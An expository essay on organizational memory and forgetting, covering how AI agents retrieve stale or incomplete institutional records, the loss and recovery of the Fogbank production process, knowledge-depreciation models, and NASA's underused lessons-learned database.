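# What failures of organizational memory teach about AI agents working inside institutions

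## How institutions remember and how AI agents use their records

Organizational memory is what an institution retains from its past and can use in present decisions. It is held in people, documents, routines, tools and structures. A hospital's memory, for example, includes its patient files, the habits of its night nurses and the layout of its wards. AI agents now draw on part of this memory too. These are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, databases and e-mail.

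A general-purpose model starts work in a company without that company's rules. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the software firm SAP Signavio, 2026) lists some of what is missing: policies, the division of roles, the layout of the computer systems, and the usual ways of handling exceptions. All of this has to come from the institution's own records, which people mostly wrote for other people.

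### Where an institution keeps its memory

The usual definition of organizational memory comes from "Organizational Memory," a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. In its most basic sense, the term refers to "stored information from an organization's history" that people can use in a current decision (quoted in Fiedler and Welpe, 2010, *How do organizations remember?*). Storage alone does not meet this definition. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) describes a storage room at the glassmaker Pilkington where every box of old records had a barcode identifying the person who deposited it, but nobody kept a list of what the boxes contained. To find anything, a searcher had to know who was likely to have owned it, and that person might have left the company or died.

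Walsh and Ungson divided organizational memory into acquiring, retaining and retrieving information, and identified where that information is kept. For example, a hypothetical chain of kitchen shops refunds unwanted goods within 60 days of purchase. Individual employees remember the rule, including an assistant who has applied it for nine years. The chain's culture, which leans toward believing customers, affects how strictly she applies it. Its routines, which Walsh and Ungson called "transformations", include the steps for refunding a returned mixer to a card. Part of the rule is also kept in the structure of roles, because a supervisor has to approve any refund above $200, and in the physical setting, which includes a returns desk with a sign above it. Outside the chain, former employees and the card company have their own records of how it has treated customers. Walsh and Ungson called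 such sources external archives.

In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson noted that this scheme leaves out internal archives such as databases and paper files, and assumed that Walsh and Ungson had overlooked them. The omission seems odd now because databases and files are nearly all that an AI agent can reach.

People draw on many more sources. Ackerman and Halverson's 18-month field study followed a telephone hotline that answered personnel questions for the thousands of employees of a Silicon Valley company. One caller's eye-care provider had no record of her coverage. Joan, who took the call, opened a record in the call-tracking system, checked the staff phone list, wrote the caller's social security number on scrap paper, and walked to a terminal behind her cubicle to look up the benefits database. By then she had used three software systems, the telephone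 system and a piece of paper, and had not yet solved the problem. She did little processing of the information itself. Her work was mostly knowing which of these "many small memories" to consult, and hotline staff also relied heavily on one another.

Some evidence suggests that writing things down helps organizations remember. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people in firms with several units, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Firms with more standardized procedures had better organizational memory, and codification, which means putting knowledge into documents and databases that anyone in the firm can use, accounted for the entire statistical link. One survey cannot establish that codification caused the better memory, but the result fits the common-sense view that a procedure helps the next person mainly if she can look it up.

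### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use at work but have not written down in any system, and sometimes cannot. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He gave the example of someone who rides a bicycle well but may be unable to explain how she keeps her balance.

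Polanyi's explanation is that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are uncertain or ignorant about the things they rely on while attending to something else. If they turn their whole attention to one of those details, he argued, they destroy its meaning. A cyclist watching the road, for example, makes many small corrections that she could not list afterwards. Polanyi widened the idea in his later book, *The Tacit Dimension*. According to the publisher's description, tacit knowledge includes tradition, inherited practices and implied values.

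Managers often use "tacit knowledge" more loosely, for anything that is still only in somebody's head. The difference matters when a company tries to equip an agent, because some of what is in people's heads can easily be written down and some can't. Suppose the long-serving assistant at the kitchen shops knows that one supplier's mixers tend to come back with a cracked seal, and refunds those whatever the date. She could write that down in a sentence, but she probably couldn't document her sense of when a customer is lying, however hard she tried. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for letting colleagues' AI assistants draw on one another's memories, acknowledges that such systems capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the partly expressed traces that surface as people work with an assistant, and not everything Polanyi meant by the term.

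### Accidental and deliberate forgetting

Institutions also forget, sometimes deliberately. *Remembrance of Things Past?* (Martin de Holan and Phillips, 2004) builds a theory of organizational forgetting from case studies of international strategic alliances. A companion article for managers, *Managing Organizational Forgetting* in MIT Sloan Management Review, sets out the resulting scheme, which classifies forgetting by whether it is accidental or deliberate and whether the knowledge is established or new.

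| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | Memory decay | Failure to capture |
| **Deliberate** | Unlearning | Avoiding bad habits |

Accidental forgetting is costly because a company may have to pay again to reinvent or buy back something it once knew. Researchers have tried to measure how fast such knowledge fades in production. Deliberate forgetting can be useful because old knowledge gets in the way of new. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, a firm may need to drop a routine that worked in its previous market or a bad habit picked up from a partner. Easterby-Smith and Lyles make a similar case but warn that forgetting also helps senior people escape responsibility for their mistakes.

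Kluge and Gronau (2018), in *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations*, argue that an organization can forget in this sense without destroying its old knowledge, as long as nothing prompts people to recall it. These prompts, which psychologists call retrieval cues, include order forms, signs, rooms, software screens and colleagues. If a manager removes an old order form, the routine that went with it gradually becomes harder to recall.

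The direct evidence for this is thin. Kluge (2023), in *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)*, found 31 empirical studies, but those of teams and whole organizations relied mostly on one-off surveys or interviews, which cannot establish causation. The laboratory work is better. In two experiments, with 66 and 105 participants, people learned an air traffic control task and then performed it under changed rules. The experimenters told some to forget the old rules, some to remember them, and others just to learn the new ones. Those told to forget applied the new rules best.

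People gradually forget rules they have stopped using, which is a nuisance when they need a rule again and a protection when the rule is obsolete. A search index differs most from human memory in lacking this effect. In a plain index, a policy page that nobody has opened for three years is as easy to find as on the day someone wrote it, unless an engineer has built in a preference for recent material or an employee has marked the page as replaced.

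### From a staff question to an agent's answer

On June 1 the kitchen chain cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30. Earlier purchases keep the 60-day period. Head office announces this in a memo, with the new limit in the first paragraph and the exception in the fourth. The policy page from March stays on the staff website, and nobody adds a note about the change.

Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mem++* that organizations usually change a decision by writing a new document and leaving the old one alone, so a policy that changes twice in a year leaves three documents on file. The March page is now a stale document, meaning that it is still available but its content no longer holds, and the 60-day limit is a superseded rule for anything bought since June 1. People who study software and records call the growing mismatch between a document and what it describes "documentation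 decay."

On July 20 a shop assistant asks the company's AI agent whether she can refund a mixer that a customer bought on June 10. Forty days have passed, so the correct answer is no.

Software had already split every document into passages, each from a paragraph to several pages long. For each passage it computed an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and it stored the passages and embeddings in an index. Retrieval means finding passages in such a collection and adding them to the model's input before it answers or acts.

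An agent can search an institution's records in several ways. Keyword search finds passages that share words with the question, so it works well for exact items such as part numbers. Similarity search compares embeddings, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, and can match "money back" with "reimbursement" even though they share no words. The agent can also browse files by listing folders, opening files and following links, much as a new employee would on a shared drive.

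Many systems combine keyword and similarity search. The method that Yehia and colleagues use, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each item a score from each ranked list and adds the scores up:

score = Σ *w* / (*γ* + rank)

Here the top item has rank 0, *w* is the weight of the list, and *γ* is a constant that keeps the first few places from dominating. Let both weights be 1 and *γ* be 60. The March page uses the word "refund" throughout, so it comes first by keyword. It comes second by similarity, and its score is 1/60 + 1/61, or about 0.0331. The opening of the June memo uses "reimbursement", so it comes only fifth by keyword (rank 4). It comes first by similarity and scores 1/64 + 1/60, or about 0.0323, so the superseded March rule ranks above it. The formula doesn't include dates, so Yehia and colleagues add separate date-based steps.

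The highest-ranked passages then enter the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Supplying every document would be slower, and Kirchdorfer and colleagues warn that irrelevant material may distract the agent from the decision. In one test by Yehia and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 17.8 out of 100 with the whole record in its prompt and 55.0 with retrieved passages. Stronger models may well close some of that gap.

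Finally, the model writes an answer or acts. If the context includes only the March page, the model will be working from text that allows the refund. If it includes both documents with their dates, the model has a fair chance of working out which one applies. If it includes only the first paragraph of the June memo, the model will answer correctly about the mixer but wrongly about a kettle bought on May 25, because splitting the memo separated the rule from its exception. An agent with access to the payment system might then refuse or issue the refund itself before anyone has checked the passages it relied on.

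Real decisions can depend on more documents than this one did. Kirchdorfer and colleagues give the example of an agent handling an invoice that does not match the purchase order. A process diagram requires clarification of any mismatch. An operating procedure allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers, but a procurement policy requires compliance review for anything involving medical equipment, whatever the amount. A system manual explains where to find the supplier's risk rating, and a help article explains that one subsidiary picks the responsible specialist by plant. A search for "price difference" would probably find the €250 limit but could easily miss the medical equipment rule, which is about the type of goods and may not mention price. At her hotline, Joan had learned which terminal to walk to. An agent needs the same kind of knowledge about where to look, and ranking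 passages by their similarity to the question is a weak substitute for it.

### Agent memory

Agent memory consists of notes or records that an agent system stores from earlier work and reads again later, which makes it different from retrieval of company documents. The kitchen chain's agent might have stored the note "refunds: 60 days" after a conversation in May. The policy page had an author, and perhaps an owner with the authority to change it, but the note came from a single conversation and nobody approved it. It can also remain in memory after somebody corrects the page.

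Developers built many of these memory systems for conversations with one person, where it is reasonable to treat a later statement as an update of an earlier one. Yehia and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in an organization, where many people write independently and with unequal authority. If a shop manager writes in August that 45 days would be fairer, a system that always uses the newest statement may record 45 days as the rule, even though the manager only expressed an opinion.

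Designers disagree about how much agents should remember for themselves. In the system that *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes, individual agents keep no lasting memory. Instead, a document catalogue stores each text with its provenance (source, author, date, version and approval) and the result of a checking step. Drafts stay inside their project until a user promotes them. In *Hivemind*, by contrast, assistants automatically capture the context of people's work for colleagues' assistants to query later. The catalogue depends on users promoting and annotating their work, and the history of corporate databases gives little reason to expect that they will. Automatic capture spares users this work, but more of what it collects will be unchecked.

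### Lost, distorted and misrouted knowledge

The June rule can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

An institution has lost knowledge when none of its records contain it and nobody it can reach remembers it. Suppose the memo contained only the 30-day limit, and a director agreed the exception for earlier purchases with the shop managers by telephone. The director and those managers then left the company in early July. No search method will find the exception, so the agent cites the memo and refuses the customer with the kettle. A supervisor who checks the answer against the memo will see nothing wrong.

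Distortion is a different problem, in which the agent gets a version of the rule that no longer matches what head office decided. This happens when the agent reads the stale March page, or a handbook entry that shortens the memo to "Refunds: 30 days". If the agent's answer shows where the rule came from, a supervisor can check it by opening the original memo and reading the fourth paragraph.

In the third case, the memo is complete and correct but misrouted. Misrouting means that information fails to reach those who need it, or reaches those who should not have it. For example, head office may have e-mailed the memo to the shop managers, while the agent's search does not cover e-mail. The chain could give all its AI systems access to the managers' mailbox, but the same e-mail has an attachment listing customers whom the company suspects of abusing refunds, and the chatbot on its public website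 could then reveal that list.

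## Lost production knowledge: the nuclear weapons material Fogbank

In the 2000s the United States struggled to make a material that its weapons plants had produced in the 1980s. The material, code-named Fogbank, is a component of some American nuclear warheads. By the time the government needed more, the old factory was gone and most of the people who had run it had retired or left. Engineers reconstructed the process from old records, but the material they made was unusable.

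The government has never published what Fogbank is made of or exactly what it does. In 2007 Thomas D'Agostino, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told senators it was an "interstage material". According to *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the defense news site The War Zone, outside experts take this to mean that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. They also believe it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid with gas where an ordinary gel has liquid.

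### From the old plant to the first refurbished warhead

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched Trident missiles. Production of the W76 ended in 1989, and in the early 1990s the government decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant. Nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76, according to a later account by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which appears in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities survived.

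In 2000 NNSA began a program to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years and recognized from the start that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a sensible plan. NNSA would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

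The plant, the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, was supposed to start work in March 2005, and its schedule had no slack. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. Late in the project, NNSA insisted on stricter rules, which meant installing earthquake-proof equipment, among other things. The manager of the W76 program could not settle the dispute because he had no authority over the construction. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time available to relearn how to make Fogbank.

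Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. GAO concluded that NNSA could have learned more such lessons before full production if it had done all the planned pilot work.

NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because computer simulations at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, were not yet good enough to show that another material would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy also preferred a material with a record in real nuclear tests, and NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet in a lessons-learned report on another warhead, the W87, the agency's staff had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

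In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished W76 warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for all the design laboratories and production plants. Usable Fogbank still did not arrive until the spring of 2008, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead that September, a year late. The Navy had to keep replacing aging parts in its old warheads while it waited.

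GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on the substitute, which it had resumed work on in 2007. The remaining $24 million went to keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, ready to start. The year's delay probably mattered more than these sums, which were small in a program whose estimated cost ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion over those years.

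### The impurity

Los Alamos published an explanation in 2009 in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Most of the original staff were no longer available, so engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and run it in a new plant that met modern health and safety requirements. According to The War Zone's summary of the article, the problem with the new Fogbank was that it was purer than the old.

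The old purification step had left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had documented this dependence, tested for the impurity or controlled its amount. The modern purification step removed more of the impurity, so the later step went wrong even though the engineers were following the process as they understood it. Once investigators traced the fault, the team worked out how much of the impurity Fogbank needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

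The original makers of Fogbank never knew about the impurity's role, whereas a director and several shop managers at the kitchen chain had known about the lost exception for earlier purchases. Making Fogbank also differed from riding a bicycle, where the rider makes corrections herself even if she can't describe them. The workers at Y-12 made no such corrections, and their cleaning method happened to leave the right amount of the impurity behind.

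So the 1980s staff could not have explained the impurity even if they had all stayed. They might have insisted on keeping the old cleaning method out of habit or caution, which would have prevented the problem. Martin de Holan and Phillips distinguish the decay of established knowledge from the failure to capture new knowledge. Fogbank doesn't fit comfortably in either category, because the institution lost a working process without ever having known why it worked.

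### Whether the agency lost the knowledge

GAO and NNSA disagree about how to describe what happened. GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", and blamed the scarcity of records from the 1980s and the departure of almost all the expert staff. In the August 2009 questions and answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, NNSA denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said it had closed a plant, had to build a new capability from scratch, and met the difficulties that come with any complex new process. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the task harder.

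GAO's description is more accurate than NNSA's denial. In March 2007 NNSA had instructions, a new plant and several years of preparation, but it could not make usable Fogbank, so in practice the knowledge was missing. NNSA has a point about the recipe, since the engineers worked from historical records and GAO itself wrote of "few" records. But the denial holds only if having instructions for making something counts as knowing how to make it.

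GAO's explanation of the loss is less convincing. Fuller records of the kind kept in the 1980s would probably not have mentioned the impurity, because nobody thought it mattered. They might have included a chemical analysis that let someone work it out later, but that is a guess.

The public record does not show how much of the delay came from lost knowledge and how much from poor management. Losing the knowledge made relearning necessary, and poor management left too little time for it. GAO points out that the new plant and the first warhead were each about a year late. With the full two years for test runs, the team might well have found the impurity in time. The management problem was not unique to Fogbank. GAO later closed its recommendation for realistic schedules as "not implemented" and found the same fault in four other warhead programs.

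Both sides of the argument over replacing old warheads used the story. Supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design, argued that old warheads could not be refurbished indefinitely because materials were being lost and staff were leaving. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by a group that favors eventual disarmament, uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite. It says Fogbank came back as soon as the government gave it "some emphasis", so existing programs were enough. That phrase seems to understate the effort, which included a failed Code Blue, but the recovery did not require the original staff.

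### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

Years before the failed batches, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a country could forget how to make nuclear weapons. They claimed that designers depend on knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". If design work stops and no new generation learns from the old one, this knowledge dies with the designers. The country would then have uninvented the weapons in a limited sense. The physics would still be in textbooks, but the country would have to repeat much of the original trial and error to build the weapons again.

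Much of their evidence comes from attempts to copy the first atomic bombs. Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, summarizes these attempts. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they still took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and the British bomb ended up with a significantly different design.

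MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. By then the laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, which contained the most explicit understanding of nuclear explosions. The designers stressed that these programs did not remove the need for human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

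The evidence from copying is suggestive but confounded. Making plutonium in a country ruined by war took an enormous effort, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so the four years the Soviet Union needed reflect its industrial capacity as well as missing skill. Designers have an obvious interest in saying that their judgment is indispensable, though they may be right. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept a limit to their argument, which is that a state prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

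Fogbank supports the general claim that written instructions can be inadequate even when experts follow them. It also shows that the missing knowledge can be a fact rather than a skill. The impurity's role was easy to write down once somebody had found it, and any engineer who read the new procedure could use it. By contrast, a designer's feel for whether a simulation is plausible may never be put into words.

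### Measuring how fast production knowledge fades

Economists and management researchers have tried to put a number on this kind of loss. They treat the knowledge that a factory has built up as a stock, which grows when the factory produces something and shrinks a little every month:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, q(t) is the output added that month, and λ is the fraction of the previous month's stock that survives. If λ is 1, K is the factory's total output to date. The ordinary learning curve, in which each unit takes less labor as total output grows, assumes this.

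Suppose a shipyard has a stock of 100 and λ is 0.96. It loses 4 a month, so building four ships a month keeps the stock level. If λ is 0.75, the same yard would have to build 25 ships a month to stand still. If production stops altogether, the stock after n months is λⁿ times what it was:

| λ per month | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 96% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
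| 0.75 | 75% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers use a factory's records of output and labor to find the value of λ that best explains its workers' productivity. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple did this in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990) for the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75, which implies that a yard would lose nearly all its accumulated knowledge within a year of stopping production.

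Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, each aircraft took more labor to build. An ordinary learning curve can't explain that, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard estimated λ at about 0.96, a loss of about 4% a month. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) re-examined the wartime shipyards and found a loss of only a few percent a month, close to Benkard's figure and far below the earlier estimate of 25%. The slower rate is now better supported, but at 4% a month a factory still loses more than a third of its knowledge after a year without production.

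Nobody has fitted this formula to Fogbank, and the published estimates come from factories that were mostly still running. Eleven years passed between the last W76 and the start of the refurbishment program. Compounding 0.96 over those 132 months leaves less than half of one percent, but that figure should not be taken seriously.

The formula also treats knowledge as one quantity that fades smoothly. K combines the workers' skill, the foremen's habits, the suppliers' reliability and the contents of the files, which don't all fade in the same way. A written procedure may still be legible after ten years when everyone who could interpret it has gone. A low λ therefore shows that a factory is losing knowledge, but not how much of the loss better records would have prevented. At Y-12, the engineers had recovered most of the process but were missing one condition that the rest depended on.

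### What an agent can recover from records

Los Alamos National Laboratory now has a tool that would have been useful to the Fogbank team. *The knowledge issue* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. Terrier's managers calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of weapons documents. Software now turns old typed and handwritten pages into digital text, and language models summarize them and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. When a researcher asks a question, Terrier returns results from relevant documents, subject to the researcher's clearance and need to know. Jennifer Roos, the technical lead, says most of the people who created the information are no longer at the laboratory.

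The laboratory gives no figures for how often Terrier finds the right document or how much time it saves. Its account therefore tells us little about how well the tool works, though it is good evidence that a weapons laboratory thinks such a tool is worth having.

An agent of this kind could have found the surviving Fogbank records much faster than the engineers did. It could also have listed every difference between the old process and the new one, including the change in purification. A strong model might well have suggested that a purer material could behave differently in a later step, which would have been valuable in 2005. But the records could not have confirmed this, because nobody had recorded the effect. Somebody would still have had to compare a batch made with the impurity to one made without it.

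How much an agent can do therefore depends heavily on what people wrote down at the time. Workers at Rocky Flats, a now-closed plant in Colorado, made the plutonium cores of thousands of nuclear weapons and kept detailed records of every step. Jason Kritter, who runs the laboratory's weapons data division, writes that these records now help the laboratory make better-informed decisions. He adds that some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases", and the laboratory relies on mentoring to pass those on.

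### Agents that interview staff

An institution could also send an agent to question people while they still work there. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested this idea on simulated companies. The agent had to describe what each column in an undocumented data table meant, what type of data it contained, and which columns were useful together. The companies had 20, 75 or 200 employees, with flat or deep hierarchies and few or many informal contacts. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, throughout, including to simulate the employees.

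In each run, one employee started with all the facts. The facts then spread between colleagues like an infection, but people became less likely to pass them on over time, so knowledge ended up unevenly scattered. The agent first questioned a random employee at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it rewrote its description, scored and criticized the new draft, and decided whether to ask the same person again or move on. If someone named a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague next.

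This is close to what Joan did at her hotline, and the agent was fairly good at it. It made about 9 contacts on average in the smallest companies and 36 in the largest. In the largest companies, it reached the employee who knew everything in only 14% of runs. That did not seem to matter much, because across all the companies, finding that person had almost no correlation with how faithful the final description was.

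The agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 820 of 864 runs (94.9%), but this is weaker than it sounds because a run succeeded if the final description mentioned every column, and the agent knew the column names before it asked anyone anything. The content scores are more informative. A language model judge gave the descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent scored its own final descriptions 7.43 out of 10 on average, and this fell to 6.75 when the scoring model could see the original.

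Fogbank's lost knowledge would have been much harder for an agent to recover than the knowledge in Zuin and colleagues' simulated company. Each simulated employee's knowledge was written into its instructions, so the employee could state all of it. Somebody in the company had every fact, and nobody had retired. Zuin and colleagues call this knowledge tacit, but it was only undocumented, which made it easier to collect. An agent that interviewed the whole 1980s team at Y-12 would have heard about the cleaning step, and perhaps a good deal about how they did it, but not that the step left something essential in the material, because nobody on the team knew.

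Real employees also forget, have other work to do, and may not want to share the knowledge that makes them hard to replace. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the agent with staff at Kunumi, the company where they work. They mention better documentation as a preliminary result but give no numbers. There is still very little evidence from real workplaces on whether agents can collect unwritten knowledge.

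### Checking an agent when the records are incomplete

People usually supervise an agent by having it cite its sources and then checking them, but that would not have been enough for Fogbank. Checking would catch a step the agent had invented to fill a gap in the records. But an agent that reported the old Fogbank process faithfully would have passed the check and still given instructions for making unusable material. The only way to find the error was to make some of the material. When nobody has carried out a procedure for years, supervision has to include a small-scale trial before anyone relies on the agent's answer. NNSA had a pilot plant for this purpose but ran it less than it had planned.

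Agents may be more useful before the knowledge is lost. The staff at Y-12 had no reason to spend time recording an impurity they thought irrelevant. Automatic logging of measurements takes little effort once the instruments are in place, and an agent can search years of logs for a variable that nobody considered important at the time. This would work only if an instrument had measured that variable.

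Agents create a further problem if they take over the work itself. In the depreciation formula, a factory maintains its stock of knowledge only by continuing to produce. If an agent handles every routine case, its supervisors get no practice, and their ability to notice a bad answer or take over in an emergency may fade. We can't tell from the estimates for ships and aircraft how fast this would happen among people who approve invoices, for example. People can practice without producing anything, but this costs money. Part of the $24 million that NNSA spent at Pantex went to maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

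## An unused archive: NASA's lessons-learned database

NASA has kept a central collection of lessons from its projects, the Lessons Learned Information System, since 1992. The system began on paper and went online in 1994 or 1995 (NASA's auditors give different dates). Unlike the staff at Y-12, who never wrote down why the Fogbank impurity mattered, NASA's engineers recorded many of their lessons, but few managers of later missions made much use of them.

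### How a lesson entered the database

*Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned*, a 2024 slide deck by Michael Bell of the Kennedy Space Center, reproduces one of the database's entries, about a test flight of the Orion capsule in December 2014. After splashdown, the recovery team needed more than seven hours to secure the capsule inside a Navy ship. According to the entry, some of the trained people had moved to other tasks, and those photographing the heat shield underwater were unfamiliar with their camera. The entry ends with recommendations, such as a study of simpler recovery methods, and a list of related documents.

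GAO's *NASA* (2002), a report to Congress, explains how the agency screened such entries. A lesson had to be factually correct, matter to operations, and identify a specific design, process or decision. One of NASA's centers usually reviewed it first, and the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance gave final approval. Reviewers checked that the lesson was relevant and contained no sensitive or proprietary information. An approved lesson stayed in the database indefinitely, and nobody checked again whether it was still current or relevant. By 2002 the database held more than 900 lessons.

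Staffing probably explains much of this. The database's administrator had several other duties, and GAO found that little effort went into managing the system beyond keeping it running, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year. In 2005 NASA wrote a more elaborate process, with committees at each center, expert validation, and legal and export checks, but all of these steps came before a lesson was published.

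Ford, one of the organizations GAO studied for comparison, ran its database of good practices differently. Experts checked the entries for accuracy, and an engineer at each plant managed the system there. Managers also had a reason to use the database, because Ford expected every plant to raise its productivity by 5% a year and the entries described ways to do it.

### The Mars losses

In 1992 NASA adopted a policy of doing projects "faster, better, cheaper". The number of projects tripled while the workforce shrank, so relatively inexperienced managers led many of them. In 1999 the agency lost two Mars spacecraft within three months. The Mars Climate Orbiter, which had cost $75 million to develop, burned up in September because its navigation software used English units instead of metric. The $113 million Mars Polar Lander vanished in December. Its engines probably shut down too early, after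 the unfolding legs produced a false signal that it had landed.

Several reviews suggested that NASA was repeating old mistakes, and the leaders of a House subcommittee asked GAO whether the agency had adequate ways of applying past lessons. One of GAO's examples was telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends back about its condition. NASA's lesson from the failure of the earlier Mars Observer mission was to collect telemetry at critical moments, but the Polar Lander could not send any during its descent. This is presumably why investigators could name only a probable cause of its failure.

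This is a weak example of a forgotten lesson. GAO calls the missing telemetry a decision, so the designers may have known the lesson and judged that they could not afford to follow it. NASA's investigators blamed cost and schedule constraints, among other things, for the Mars failures. If the designers knew the lesson, a better search tool would only have reminded them of something they had already considered.

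NASA's current web page *Lessons Learned* treats applying a lesson as a separate step from collecting, recording and disseminating it. NASA counts a lesson as applied when it changes how people work, for example through a new checklist, handbook or policy. An engineer who follows the new checklist benefits from the lesson without opening the database.

### The 2001 survey

For its *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), GAO sent questions to all 192 of NASA's program and project managers and received 115 usable replies, a 60% response rate.

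| Managers who... | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| had submitted a lesson in the past two years | 23% |
| had submitted none | 43% |
| did not know | 30% |
| had looked for lessons in the database in the past two years | 45% |
| had applied a lesson from the database | 17.5% |
| had not heard of the database before the survey | 27% |
| found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 53% |

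Most of the managers who had searched the database had therefore not applied anything from it. Actual use may have been even lower, because managers with no interest in lessons were probably less likely to answer a survey about them. GAO thought non-response made little difference, since the replies came from NASA's different fields of work in roughly the right proportions. But within each field, managers who were interested in lessons may still have been more likely to reply.

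Many managers complained about searching the database. One respondent had to sort through irrelevant lessons to find a few "jewels", and an official told GAO that reviewing the whole database took about two weeks. One project team did read every lesson and attached the relevant ones to its plan as an appendix. Contractors, who do much of NASA's work, could not easily search the database.

Managers also complained that they had little time to write or read lessons, and 39% thought that applying lessons contributed little or only somewhat to a mission's success. Some feared that admitting a mistake would make them look like bad managers. One wrote that people "are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up".

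Managers learned mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues, and the improvement they most wanted was more mentoring. Joan and her colleagues at the hotline worked in much the same way. This seems to have served the managers fairly well within their own programs, but they knew much less about lessons from other centers, a gap NASA had built the database to fill.

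### The 2012 audit

A decade later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it, but only six described it as useful. Another reported finding nothing of value, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

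New lessons were also scarce. From 2006 to 2009 the agency added only 20 to 23 a year. It added 94 in 2010, but 78 of those were about the Space Shuttle and came from a single center.

Funding had little visible effect on how many lessons a center supplied. Between 2008 and 2010 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft, received $70,000 for this work and supplied 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and supplied five. That comes to $2,000 a lesson at JPL and $94,000 at Glenn, but these figures overstate the gap. A NASA manager told the auditors that Glenn's money also paid for knowledge sharing across the agency, and JPL added money from its own budget.

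Glenn was also one of only two centers that followed the official process in full. The other, JPL, had an internal lessons process that covered all its projects. The most likely explanation for JPL's lead is that its staff were already writing lessons for their own use, so sending some to the central database took little extra work.

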